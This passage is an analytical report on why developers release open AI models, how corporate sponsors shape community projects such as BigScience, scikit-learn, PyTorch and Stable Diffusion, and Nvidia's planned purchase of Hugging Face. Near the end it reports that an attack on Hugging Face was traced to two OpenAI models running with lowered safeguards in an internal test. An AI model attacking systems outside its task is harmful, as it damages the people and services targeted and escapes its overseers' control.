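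Linåker and colleagues sort the reasons for releasing open models into social, economic and technological ones. These categories overlap and do not separate profit from non-profit motives. They use one BigScience member's remark about wanting recognition to illustrate both a social motive (the respect of peers) and an economic one (a reputation for expertise). They do not count how many interviewees gave each reason, so the study shows the range of motives but not which are most common.

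The researchers acknowledge that interviewees may have presented their projects favourably. They checked the interviews against online sources and asked the interviewees to verify their findings, but neither step would reveal a commercial motive that an interviewee chose not to mention. The sample consists of successful and well-known projects. One of the paper's four authors also works for Hugging Face, which runs one of the 14 projects and coordinated another.

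Linåker and colleagues call it striking that safety hardly came up in their interviews. This is weak evidence that developers neglect safety, because the questions were about collaboration, motives and governance, and a developer who tests models thoroughly might not have mentioned it. But the researchers did ask why people took part, and none of the reasons they recorded was making AI safer.

### EleutherAI

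At least some members of EleutherAI, one of the 14 projects, cared about safety from the start. The group began in July 2020 as volunteers on Discord, a chat service. OpenAI had built GPT-3, then an unusually capable language model, but had not released its weights. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recall in *EleutherAI*, an account by members of the group, that the aim was to build a public replica. The early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from outside machine learning. They wanted outsiders to be able to use and study such a model so that companies could not hide its dangers.

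The group later released four language models, with 1.3 billion to 20 billion parameters. Phang and colleagues say each was the largest public English-language model of its type at the time. The group also published the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, and a set of tools for testing language models that other developers adopted.

In the terms used in research on open-source software, the main motive of EleutherAI's members was ideology, since they believed that people should be able to inspect powerful models. Learning and kinship also mattered. Phang and colleagues describe newcomers with little background in computer science who were leading research projects within weeks. Many people joined no project and came only for the conversation.

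EleutherAI's members received no direct pay, and the group found it hard to keep them committed. Some lost their enthusiasm and delivered their work late or not at all. This supports part of the argument that volunteers neglect tedious tasks, but Phang and colleagues don't say whether safety work suffered more than other work. They also don't compare EleutherAI with a paid team, which might have missed deadlines too.

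Although the work was unpaid, the computing power wasn't free. In 2022 the group thanked six backers for money and computing resources:

- CoreWeave and Lambda Labs, companies that rent out GPUs;
- TPU Research Cloud, a Google programme that lends the company's AI chips to researchers;
- Stability AI, a company that develops image models;
- The Eye, an online archive;
- Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub.

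The most famous volunteer project in open-source AI combined unpaid labour with commercial sponsorship from early on. Phang and colleagues don't state how much each backer gave, or why, but a company that rents out GPUs might well see a large public model as good advertising.

EleutherAI now has paid staff. One interviewee told Linåker and colleagues that EleutherAI, as a non-profit, does not need to make others dependent on its products the way a company might. Its members have nevertheless done work that benefits companies. When Meta published its first Llama model, EleutherAI volunteers and Hugging Face employees made it easier to use by writing a version for Hugging Face's software library, mostly adapted from EleutherAI's own code.

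### Academics and public institutions

University researchers often want others to be able to reproduce their results. OpenGPT-X began in 2021 when a researcher and his supervisor, out of scientific interest, applied for a grant to build an open model like GPT-3. Company labs can share this motive. A team at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, set out to reproduce DeepSeek's R1 because DeepSeek had published the weights but not the data or the training framework.

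Reproducibility, a scientific motive for openness, also has practical benefits for the original developers. Two outside researchers, Land and Bartolo, found that certain tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, made language models fail in strange but repeatable ways. They suspected that the models had seen these tokens too rarely in training, a suspicion that is much easier to check when a developer has published the training data. Ai2, an American non-profit research institute that publishes its data, told Linåker and colleagues that this finding led to work that improved its models.

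Academics also have career reasons to release their work openly. A member of Masakhane said that open work gets more use and more citations, which count towards promotion. Most academics probably want citations both for esteem and for a better job, so their profit and non-profit motives are hard to separate. Masakhane also trains students in programming and research, and several have gone on to graduate study abroad.

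Publicly funded bodies have another reason to release their work, since taxpayers have already paid for it. The National Library of Norway releases whatever the law and its agreements allow because the government funds it. An OpenGPT-X researcher felt that a model trained at public expense should go back to the public. This reason applies to the institution as much as to its staff, and it can lead to a release even when nobody there is enthusiastic about open source.

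A duty to publish a model doesn't necessarily include a duty to maintain it, however. The Norwegian library released all the code for its speech-recognition model, but the model's developer thinks only two to four people have built on it. He said the library lacks the resources to adapt and document the code for general use and does not see this as its role. If publicly funded developers think their duty ends at release, that duty gives them no reason to fix faults later.

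Governments fund open models partly for commercial reasons. Many want models that suit their national languages and reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers. According to Hugging Face, South Korea named five developers as national champions in 2025, including the telecommunications company SK Telecom and the cloud arm of the internet company Naver. Public funding therefore doesn't guarantee that either the government or the recipient has a non-profit motive.

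### Companies

Companies that release models usually say they want many people to build on them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that wide use of Llama would help Meta improve it. A Meta developer told Linåker and colleagues that the company promotes Llama for other firms' products, from phones to medical devices. He estimated that Llama and its derivatives had 650 million downloads, and that people had fine-tuned and re-uploaded about 60,000 versions.

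Reputation and recruitment are motives too. The Ant Group developer said that companies contribute to open projects partly to see their names in the next release announcement. The Beijing Academy of AI, a non-profit institute with industry support, finds that openness attracts talented people who might otherwise work in industry. By coordinating BigScience, Hugging Face also learned how to improve its website and software libraries.

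Linåker and colleagues list further possible reasons from earlier studies of open-source software. Companies open their software to share the cost of development, depend less on a dominant supplier and encourage technical standards that suit their own products. All of these could apply to models, but standards may be hard to agree on. A Hugging Face developer said a single shared framework for training models would be useful, but that some teams want one ready for commercial production while others want a simple one for experiments.

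Companies rarely admit that they release a model to weaken a rival, so observers mostly have to infer this motive. A free model makes it harder for competitors to charge for a similar one. A company that earns its money from something else, such as advertising or chips, loses little by giving a model away. In 2023 a leaked memo by Google developers warned that the company had "no moat", or lasting advantage, against open source, and recommended that Google try to own the ecosystem around it. The memo shows that some people inside Google saw open source as a matter of competition, but not that the company adopted their advice.

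Open models take users from closed ones. Mozilla reports that on 3 August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google as the most requested developer on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models. Google had held that position for 51 weeks. DeepSeek's release had this effect, but that doesn't prove DeepSeek intended it.

Free weights can also help a company sell something else. Nvidia, which sells the chips that most models run on, has become the strongest contributor of new repositories among the large technology companies that Hugging Face tracks. Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, has invested in chips designed to run open models in Chinese data centres. DeepSeek charges to run its models for customers. On 16 August 2026 it raised its list price for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the previous level, if Mozilla's multiples are ratios of the new price to the old. Customers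 who run the weights on their own machines don't pay that price.

A company that releases open models for commercial reasons may change its policy when those reasons change, and several companies have changed theirs. The Chinese search company Baidu published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 repositories in 2025. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had preferred closed models but also began to release open ones, while ByteDance and Tencent published eight to nine times as much as before. Hugging Face links the surge to the success of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025. OpenAI, which had long kept its leading language models closed, released two open-weight models in August 2025. In September 2026, Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote that a major American laboratory had returned to open weights within the previous six weeks.

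A developer may also promise to publish a model's weights but not yet have done so. Mozilla's chart of leading models in September 2026 has a separate category for these models.

DeepSeek had shown that an open release could win worldwide attention, which gave other companies good reason to copy it. Baidu's move to open source within a year probably owed more to this than to a change in its employees' beliefs. A rival's launch seems to have changed what these companies released and when. This gives some support to the argument that commercial competition makes developers hurry, but it does not show that any of them cut their testing short.

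### People who upload modified models

Little of this evidence concerns the many individuals who upload adapters and other modified models. Linåker and colleagues deliberately excluded hobby projects. Judging by the review in *Learning From the Best*, research on Hugging Face has looked mainly at how people name, license, document and reuse models. *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people who had uploaded and documented generative models, some of them from independent communities, but it covers their documentation rather than their motives.

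The motives of people who make adapters for image models are somewhat better documented. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* cites a 2026 study by Mink, Qin and Redmiles as finding that these motives range from harmless customisation to deliberately creating sexual content. Some people work for a reward. On Civitai, a website for sharing image models, users can offer a bounty for something they want made, and *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) finds that most bounties are for LoRA adapters.

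Apart from those seeking bounties, many people may well make adapters for amusement or praise rather than profit. But *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* cites a study of 221,304 items on Civitai, of which 33,804, or 15.27%, were flagged as targeting real individuals. Not every such item is harmful, and popular image sites are a poor guide to people who adapt language models for translation or medicine. Still, a person with no profit motive can also lack concern for the people a model affects. Those who expect more care from non-profit contributors are usually thinking of volunteers like EleutherAI's rather than hobbyists who make image adapters.

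### Heads, use and control

In numerical terms, individuals do most of the model sharing. *The AI Community Building the Future?* analysed 348,181 models on Hugging Face in October 2023. It found that 87% had a single contributor, and that 89% of about 100,000 developers had never worked on the same model repository as anyone else.

These figures probably exaggerate how many people work alone, because a team can build a model elsewhere and have one member upload it. BLOOM had 18 recorded contributors, more than any other model on the site, but BigScience, the project that built it, had more than 1,000 volunteers.

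Use was far more concentrated than membership. In the same 2023 data, 71% of models had no downloads, and 1% of models accounted for 99% of all downloads. Hugging Face's 2026 figures look less extreme, but they don't show that use has spread out, because they cover each model's whole life, while the 2023 count probably covered only the previous 30 days.

Established organisations made many of the popular models in 2023. *The AI Community Building the Future?* looked at the 100 models that appeared most often in Spaces, the demonstration apps on Hugging Face. Meta, Google, Stability AI, OpenAI, Microsoft and Fudan University made 32 of them. Another five came from an individual account whose owner worked for Stability AI. EleutherAI did better among the 100 models that most often appeared alongside others in the same app. It made 15 of those, more than Meta (12) or anyone else.

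By 2025, individuals had slightly overtaken companies in model downloads, according to Longpre and colleagues, and Hugging Face ranks individual users fourth among the sources of new trending models. But many of their models are built on a company's. People have made more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Counting every model with a Qwen tag raises the total to over 200,000, roughly a tenth of the public models Hugging Face hosted at the end of 2025.

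Non-profit projects depend on companies' releases in the same way. SpeakLeash built Bielik on a model from the French company Mistral, AI Singapore has used Meta's and Google's models, and Masakhane adapted Llama. These projects choose their own aims and languages, but the company has already decided what went into the original training data and how much to disclose about it. The company can also set conditions, as Llama's licence does by requiring derivatives to keep the Llama name and very large users to get special permission. The Ant Group developer could not apply for access because he was in mainland China.

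A company that releases a model still controls the next one, so those who build on its models depend on it. EleutherAI, BigScience, Ai2 and OpenGPT-X avoided this dependence by training their own models, but each needed a government, donor or company to supply the computing power. Individuals therefore lead in number of contributors and, narrowly, in recorded downloads, while a much smaller group of mostly commercial developers controls the models that the others start from. That group decides whether to filter the original training data and how long to test before the first release. After that, the safeguards depend on the individuals, since anyone who fine-tunes a model can weaken them, on purpose or by accident.

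## What changes when a company pays for an open project

Few volunteers can train a large model without someone else's computers, or maintain popular software for years without pay. A company that pays for these may get only a logo on the project's web page, or it may get the final say over every release. The amount it spends is a poor guide to how much control it has. A better guide is whether the contributors could carry on without the company, and what they could take with them if they left.

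### Five forms of sponsorship

| Form | How it can change priorities | Who decides on a release | If the company stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation or membership fee | Little, unless it comes with conditions or a committee seat | The maintainers | Other donors may fill the gap |
| Computing grant | Towards work that fits the machines and the dates | Usually the project | An unfinished training run ends |
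| Employed maintainer | Towards features the employer needs | The maintainers together, including the employee | The employee moves to other work |
| Company-run project | Towards the company's own plans | The company | Outsiders can copy what it has published, but must staff the work themselves |
| Purchase of the platform | Towards whatever the owner's rules favour, for every project there | Each project, though the owner can remove, hide or promote its work | Every project has to move |

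Donations are often too small to buy influence. Some companies let employees vote on which projects to fund, and *Public-private funding models in open source software development* (Osborne, 2024) notes that these funds typically award up to $10,000 for one year. That is too little to hire an engineer for a year, so projects are unlikely to depend on it.

A computing grant can affect a project's safety decisions even if the company never interferes. Suppose a company lends a project its chips for three months, and in the tenth week the volunteers find dangerous material in the training data. Filtering the data and starting again would run past the end of the loan and require a second grant, so the volunteers are under pressure to release the model as it stands.

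An employed maintainer has obligations to both the project and a manager. She may love the project, and being paid may weaken that feeling, as the theory of motivation crowding predicts. Whether or not it does, her employer can reassign her, which it can't do to a volunteer.

In a company-run project, the company employs the maintainers and often holds the rights to the code. Outsiders who dislike its decisions can still fork the project, which means copying the code and developing their own version. Any fork needs programmers, but a group that forks an AI model also needs computing power if it wants to train a successor instead of adapting the old weights. The threat to fork is therefore weaker in AI than in ordinary software.

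### How scikit-learn limits its sponsors

scikit-learn is a free library of machine-learning methods for the programming language Python. It is software, not a model, and a community of maintainers runs it. Between November 2021 and April 2023 Osborne interviewed 25 of its maintainers and funders about the effects of public and private money.

The project has received both public and corporate money. Inria, France's public computer science research institute, has spent an estimated €1.5 million on it since 2010, including salaries and office space. Companies can join a consortium for €30,000, €50,000 or €100,000 a year. In November 2021 the French government announced a €32 million grant to expand the library and develop related tools, more than twenty times Inria's estimated spending over 13 years.

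Some companies also pay individual maintainers. Nvidia pays for a full-time maintainer to make the library work with its chips. The other maintainers agreed to this, and users who own those chips will benefit. But Nvidia's money makes this feature more likely to be built than others the community might have ranked higher. A sponsor can change a project's priorities this way without breaking any rules or persuading the community that they should change.

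Consortium members have a say in the technical roadmap through a committee. The committee can overrule the maintainers only when fewer than two-thirds of them agree.

The maintainers have turned sponsors down. One company asked for documentation changes that two maintainers regarded as free advertising and found unacceptable. Such disputes are rare, though one ended a company's membership.

The government asked for a bigger change. Officials wanted scikit-learn to move into deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's large models, to give France an alternative to American software. The maintainers said that deep learning was not their speciality and that enough of the money had to go to maintenance, and the officials conceded. The officials also wanted free data-science tools that would not compete with French companies. This is close to a contradiction, since a free tool competes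 with anyone who sells a similar one.

The grant had still not arrived seventeen months after the announcement, but scikit-learn could wait because it had other income. A project that had hired people expecting the money would have been in trouble. Osborne concludes that the private funders understood the need for maintenance, while public money allowed longer-term planning but could favour new work over maintenance.

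Companies that contribute code but no money can add to the maintainers' workload. Google's employees opened more issues and proposed more changes than any other company's, yet Google had not funded the project directly. François Goupil, the community manager, told Osborne that such contributions are useful but give the maintainers more to review. He would rather the companies paid for a maintainer.

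This evidence comes from one project with unusually patient public backers, and Osborne could recruit only three representatives of commercial sponsors. It does show that a sponsor can fund a project without gaining the right to make its decisions. It is less clear whether an AI model project could copy the arrangement, because consortium fees on this scale wouldn't pay for many large training runs.

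### Why Meta gave PyTorch away

A company can also give up control of a project it already runs. Meta developed PyTorch, a software library that researchers use to build and train neural networks. In September 2022 it transferred PyTorch to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The new foundation took over the website, code repository and social media accounts. Nine companies, including Meta, Google Cloud and Nvidia, got seats on its governing board. PyTorch kept its existing technical governance, however, so the transfer didn't by itself change who decided what went into the code.

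In *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, Osborne (2024) examined Meta's donation of PyTorch and 42 other donations of AI software. He read the pitches and announcements, surveyed 16 maintainers, and interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation employees. None of PyTorch's maintainers took part, so the study's account of Meta's motives is mostly guesswork by people from other projects.

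Some of them guessed that Meta wanted PyTorch to become the industry standard and eliminate Google's rival library, TensorFlow. One called the donation "a death knell to TensorFlow." Others thought that companies with a seat on the board would invest more in the software. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that wide use of PyTorch is valuable because it lets Meta adopt outside research that uses the same tools. That fits the guesses, but it better explains why Meta wants others to use PyTorch than why it gave up ownership.

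Individual employees matter more in decisions to donate a project than company announcements suggest. Among 16 respondents, developers drove the decision in six projects (38%), managers in seven (44%), and people who were both in two (13%). Some developers wanted to give something back to open source, and some expected a better reputation and better jobs. The maintainer of Ludwig, a tool for building AI models, was leaving his company during a restructuring and wanted the project, which he called his "baby", to survive.

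Some employees had to persuade their managers to make a project open source. The maintainers of Kedro, a data-science tool from a consulting firm, said clients kept asking what would happen if the team disappeared. One maintainer suspected that senior managers would never have agreed to open the code without this pressure. So a donation can serve both the company's profit motive and an employee's non-profit motive, and readers can't tell from the press release which one led to it.

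All 16 respondents said that attracting new contributors was an important reason to donate. The results for PyTorch were disappointing. Osborne cites a 2024 study by Yue and Nagle, who found that Meta contributed significantly less after it donated PyTorch. Chip makers and similar companies contributed more, app developers and cloud providers contributed about as much as before, and total activity did not rise. Chip makers have a clear reason to work on whatever makes their chips run well, but less reason to take over any dull tasks that Meta's engineers stopped doing.

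Osborne discloses that he was a research contractor for the Linux Foundation when he did this study. His doctoral thesis, *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2025), describes the contract work as a part-time job that grew out of a summer internship. The connection probably helped him get interviews, but the people in his sample had chosen the foundation and might want to defend that choice.

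He also notes that companies had not yet transferred AI models to foundations in the same way. One difficulty is that a foundation would own only the existing version of a model. It could decide on the licence and documentation for the weights, but it would need another sponsor to train the next version.

### BigScience, with a thousand volunteers and one company

BigScience, the workshop that produced BLOOM, used state-subsidised time on a public supercomputer. Its contributors came from 66 countries, according to Linåker and colleagues. Between 12 and 45 Hugging Face employees worked on it full time, alongside about 1,000 volunteers, and an officer of the company had final authority.

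By head count, this was overwhelmingly a volunteer project. By hours it may not have been. Assume a 40-hour week. Twelve employees then work 480 hours a week, and 45 employees work 1,800. The volunteers match them only if

average volunteer hours per week = employees × 40 / 1,000,

which is about 29 minutes with 12 employees and 1 hour 48 minutes with 45. Some volunteers surely gave much more than that. But a list of a thousand contributors to any project usually includes many who did one small task or attended a few meetings. It is quite possible that Hugging Face's staff did half the work or more.

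Between them, the volunteers spoke dozens of languages and could judge text in each, which a company with 45 people on a project can't easily do. Working groups also gave them a say in decisions a company would normally make alone.

Some BigScience participants complained that the project decided too much by committee. The sponsor was probably not to blame, since a company in full control would have needed fewer committees. BigScience had both consultation, which takes time, and a person who could end the discussion, although large volunteer projects usually have to choose between the two.

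Final authority matters most when a deadline is close. Suppose that one working group wants to remove a dataset because of privacy concerns, another wants to keep it, and the officer has to choose before the supercomputer time starts on Monday. If he removes the data, the company has acted as a safeguard. If he keeps it, the volunteers who objected can resign, but the project keeps its access to the supercomputer. The arrangement gives him the power to be careful but doesn't guarantee that he will be.

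BigScience was a temporary workshop, so its support was always going to end. Anyone could keep using and adapting BLOOM after its release in 2022 because the weights were public. But the volunteers could not train a successor without new computing time and, judging by the hours above, many new full-time staff.

### Who could release Stable Diffusion

In 2022 Stability AI, a British start-up, wanted to delay the release of a version of Stable Diffusion, a popular image model, but one of its partners released it anyway. The model grew out of research by a group at LMU Munich and by Runway, an American company that makes video-editing tools. Stability AI supplied the computing power for training. When the first public version appeared in August 2022, many people thought of it as Stability AI's model.

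The partners then disagreed over version 1.5. Stability AI offered it through its own paid service but held back the weights. On 20 October, Runway published the weights on Hugging Face. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take them down, calling the release a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face marked the page as disputed and waited for a formal legal request.

Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied publicly that the model continued research by Runway and LMU Munich, and that Runway had breached nobody's rights. He pointedly thanked Stability AI for donating computing power, since a donation would give Stability AI no veto over the release. Stability AI soon withdrew its request, so no court decided who was entitled to release the model.

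Stability AI's reasons for the delay were at least partly about safety. Daniel Jeffries, its chief information officer, wrote that regulators and the public had asked the company to do more to prevent illegal and harmful uses. A month earlier, an American member of Congress had complained about the first release. Jeffries also worried that a careless release could lead to rules that would damage open-source AI. These reasons may well have been sincere, but they were also convenient, because anyone who wanted version 1.5 had to use Stability AI's service as long as the weights were private.

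A month later, in November 2022, Stability AI did control the release of version 2.0, and this time the dispute was with its users. The company had filtered sexual images from the data before training the model. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, argued that an open model should not be able to draw both children and sexual content, because users could combine the two and the company could not stop them.

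Many users were angry. They called the filtering censorship and complained that the model drew human bodies badly. They also complained that it was worse at imitating celebrities and living artists. Mostaque blamed that on a separate change. Stability AI had replaced the component that interprets the user's text, and the new one had learned fewer names. Some users stayed with version 1.5, which was still available.

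Stability AI loosened the filter within two weeks. The filter used a classifier that estimates the probability that an image is unsafe. According to its model cards, the company trained version 2.0 only on images that scored below 0.1, then made version 2.1 by training the model further on images that scored up to 0.98. It said the first filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people, which is plausible at such a strict threshold. But the case shows how hard it is for a company to keep an unpopular safeguard when users can go back to an earlier model without it.

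In August 2024, Runway removed its models from Hugging Face, including Stable Diffusion 1.5. Other people uploaded copies. By then, neither Runway, which had released version 1.5, nor Stability AI, which had wanted to delay the release, could withdraw it.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In each of these cases the sponsor had a claim on one project. Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, signed on 2 September 2026, covers the site where millions of projects publish their work. Hugging Face's stockholders will receive about $11.9 billion, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Confirms $13 Billion Deal To Acquire Open-Weight AI Platform Hugging Face*, and employees will receive up to about $1 billion in equity to encourage them to stay. If that equity is in Nvidia shares, the people who run the platform will have a personal stake in Nvidia's chip business.

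Hindustan Times' *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, approached Nvidia during the summer because his company needed more resources, scale and visibility. A year earlier, he had refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia. That offer would have valued Hugging Face at $7 billion (Lilly, 2026, *It's Official*), so Nvidia would have owned about 7% of it. Delangue has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI, but the deal he later proposed gives Nvidia full ownership of Hugging Face.

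Nvidia has made four main promises:

- Hugging Face will remain an open platform;
- people can continue to upload and download the models and datasets they choose;
- the platform will continue to support other companies' chips;
- nobody will have to use Nvidia's computing power to build or deploy models there.

*NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), an Inside the Suits page that tracks executives' promises, finds the first three in Nvidia's filing with the American financial regulator but attributes the fourth to Jensen Huang personally. This slightly understates the company's commitment to the fourth, because Huang made the same promise on Nvidia's official blog. Even so, a successor could reinterpret a chief executive's blog post more easily than a formal filing.

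The promises also leave a lot out. The technology blogger Tim Cadenbach suggested that Nvidia might give its own products more visibility in search results or provide better support for models that suit its chips. Nvidia could do both and still let everyone upload and download freely. None of the four promises concerns safety. Huang said Nvidia can help improve safety and model evaluation on the platform, but he didn't commit the company to a number of moderators or a response time.

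An owner who takes the promise of free uploads literally might remove fewer harmful models. This is less likely because the openness promised in the filing is "consistent with Hugging Face's existing practices", which include removing models that break its content policy.

Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, so nobody can yet say whether it has kept its promises. The US Department of Justice has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Officials have also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps to run supercomputers. AI specialists had worried that the SchedMD deal would affect their access to the software, and Nvidia promised to keep it open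 too. The inquiries may not lead to any action.

Second, Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 11 November 2026. His resignation doesn't cancel the commitments in the filing, but a different leader will be responsible for honouring them. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that Delangue promised to keep fighting for open-source AI, and that Hugging Face gave no details of its talks with Colette Kress, the interim chief executive.

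Some users had already started to prepare for Hugging Face to close. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late*, published shortly before the resignation, describes a blogger who predicted that this would happen if Huang fell and urged people to save their favourite models. Delangue replied that the company would keep operating. Other users thought Nvidia would be foolish to harm a site that helps it sell chips.

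Saving copies is a reasonable precaution for a developer who depends on one model, but it weakens one of the few safety practices that work after release. Hugging Face can remove a harmful model from its site but not from private archives. Distrust of the new owner could therefore make moderation less effective even if Nvidia does nothing wrong, and could also make it harder to defend. In October a security publication, Hive Security, discussed the removal of a modified version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 for breaking the content policy. According to Qazinform, Hive Security stressed that no evidence connected the removal with Nvidia, which didn't own the site.

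### Do sponsors corrupt community norms?

Critics of commercial sponsorship say that companies gradually replace a community's norms with their own. This criticism has some merit. A sponsor tried to get advertising into scikit-learn's documentation, and Nvidia's money influences which features the library gets. Stability AI tried to stop a release on the grounds that it had provided computing power, which its partner regarded as a gift.

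The best counterargument to concerns about sponsor influence is that communities can write rules, which sponsors often accept because they need the software more than control. scikit-learn's maintainers refused the advertising and kept most of their sponsors. The largest attempt to redirect their work came from a government, so profit-seeking funders aren't the only ones who apply this pressure.

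This reply works well for scikit-learn, whose maintainers had several sources of income and the backing of a public institute. It works less well for volunteers who depend on one company's staff or computers, because they can have the same rules and still be unable to refuse the company. Refusals are also only the visible part of the problem. If maintainers never propose work that no sponsor would pay for, interviewers have no dispute to ask about.

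Whether a sponsor has corrupted a community's norms also depends on which norm is meant. Users who objected to Stability AI's filter were defending openness, or at least their freedom to make what they liked. Someone who cares mainly about preventing abuse would say the company was trying to improve the community's norms and gave in too soon.

### Do sponsors supply discipline that volunteers lack?

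The opposite claim is that companies make open projects more careful because they have full-time staff, managers and a reputation to lose. BigScience supports part of this claim. A thousand people with other jobs would have struggled to prepare for a fixed training date without a core of employees and someone who could make final decisions. scikit-learn's commercial sponsors understood that maintenance costs money. Of the companies behind Stable Diffusion, the one that paid for the computing power asked for more time.

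But BigScience is mainly evidence of discipline in meeting a deadline, which is different from discipline in postponing one. A stronger objection to the claim is that a sponsor stays cautious only while caution serves its interests and it controls the project. Stability AI lost control of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to Runway, which released the model even though it was also a company with managers and a reputation of its own. Stability AI kept control of version 2.0 but relaxed the filter when users complained. Meta's engineers did less for PyTorch once Meta no longer owned it.

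scikit-learn suggests that discipline can come from the maintainers themselves. They were the ones who insisted on money for maintenance when the government wanted expansion. Many of them were not volunteers, since Inria, universities and companies paid their salaries, but no single employer could overrule them. They had the time that comes with a salary and could still say no to the people who provided it.

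## How community values shape decisions to release or restrict

A community that controls its own releases has to decide whether to publish a model, and on what terms. Members who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about releasing it because they hold different values. Four values come up often in open AI projects: freedom to use software for any purpose, distrust of gatekeepers, scientific openness, and care for the people a model affects.

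### Four values that conflict

Suppose that volunteers have built a model that can imitate anyone's voice from a short recording.

| Value | What people who hold it want | What it recommends for the voice model |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to use for any purpose | Users decide for themselves what software is for | Publish it under an ordinary open-source licence, with no built-in limits |
| Distrust of gatekeepers | No small group controls who has a powerful technology | Publish the weights, so that nobody can cut off access later |
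| Scientific openness | Others can check the work and build on it | Publish the data, code and test results, though access for researchers may be enough |
| Care for those affected | People who never chose to use the model come to no harm | Withhold it, or forbid imitation without consent |

All four are non-profit motives, because none is a wish to make money for oneself or an employer. In the research on software contributors, the first three would mostly count as ideology and the fourth as altruism. But altruism can favour release as well as restriction. A contributor may want to help patients who have lost their speech, or to protect people whose voices strangers will imitate.

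Open projects often appeal to several values at once. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told the US Senate that the group's founders thought OpenAI had held back research, including work on GPT-3's limitations and biases, by not releasing the model. This view combines scientific openness with distrust of gatekeepers. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) supports open models because they promote competition through local control and lower costs, an argument that doesn't depend on safety.

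### EleutherAI's case for release

EleutherAI's volunteers took the risks of AI seriously and released large language models anyway. When others worried about misuse, co-founder Connor Leahy posted a justification on the group's blog, as InfoQ (2021) reported. EleutherAI argues there that releasing a model like GPT-3 would make the world safer:

1. Some important safety research requires access to a large model's weights, especially research into how models work internally. Some abilities also appear only in large models.
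2. The first AI powerful enough to transform society may be a scaled-up version of existing models, so research on existing models could help people control it.
3. Models of GPT-3's size can't cause a catastrophe, since GPT-3 already exists and hasn't caused one.
4. The most dangerous people and organisations can build such a model themselves, so withholding one won't stop them.
5. So a release adds little danger and makes a lot of safety research possible.

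Premise 1 is the strongest. Outsiders can do useful work. In one small example, they discovered faulty tokens, and their discovery helped Ai2 improve its models.

Premise 4 rests on two estimates that EleutherAI doesn't support with data. One is that OpenAI's paper did more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 by showing that the method was simple. The other is that the most dangerous 1% of actors are likely to cause more than 99% of the harm. Several well-funded groups had already built similar models, so it's plausible that a government could do the same. But someone who wants to harass a former partner can't train a large language model, so a free download helps him, even though his share of the world's total harm may be tiny.

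EleutherAI also objects to companies that sell access to a model while keeping the weights private, then claim credit for safety. It compares this to security theatre, precautions that look reassuring but achieve little. It argues that troll farms and social media algorithms were more serious threats to public debate, and that restricting language models would leave them in place.

EleutherAI acknowledges that the argument has a limit. It would not release a truly unprecedented model, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. A quadrillion parameters is 50,000 times the size of the largest model EleutherAI had released by 2022. Premise 3 fails for an unprecedented model because nobody else would already have run one without disaster.

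The case for release depends on another developer having already made a model available. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 through a service that it could monitor and switch off. No catastrophe occurred under those conditions, but that is only weak evidence for the safety of a model that anyone can run unobserved.

Phang and colleagues say that EleutherAI considered major releases carefully, but that its public discussions moved too freely for the same scrutiny. In those discussions, the group relied on community norms to stop people from sharing dangerous information.

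### The same argument from Nvidia and Microsoft

By July 2026 much of the technology industry was making a similar case. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the leading American models, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reports that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese models. On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. The letter began with 25 signatories (Fortune, 2026) and had 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), which also says that Microsoft shepherded it.

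Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies and non-profits that share open security tools. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* and the letter make largely the same argument:

1. Closed models aren't inherently safe. Attackers can breach or misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.
2. If only a few companies control advanced AI, one company's failure can affect everyone who relies on it.
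3. Open weights let many researchers find faults and develop safeguards.
4. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models that they can adapt and run on their own machines.
5. So open models can make AI safer, and broad restrictions on them would weaken defenders.

Nvidia's main evidence for premise 4 is an attack on Hugging Face that month. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Nvidia says the model allowed Hugging Face to examine more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. OpenAI later traced the attack to two of its own models, which were running with lowered safeguards in an internal test.

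The incident is good evidence that closed models can be dangerous and that a defender may need a model that won't refuse. It is much weaker evidence about whether open weights help defenders more than attackers, since the next attacker can download GLM 5.2 too. A closed developer might also have solved Hugging Face's problem by giving verified defenders a version with fewer refusals.

Premise 3 is only that many people *can* look for faults. Whether they do depends on who has the time and skill, and the letter includes no figures on this. A model that few people use may never get a serious independent check.

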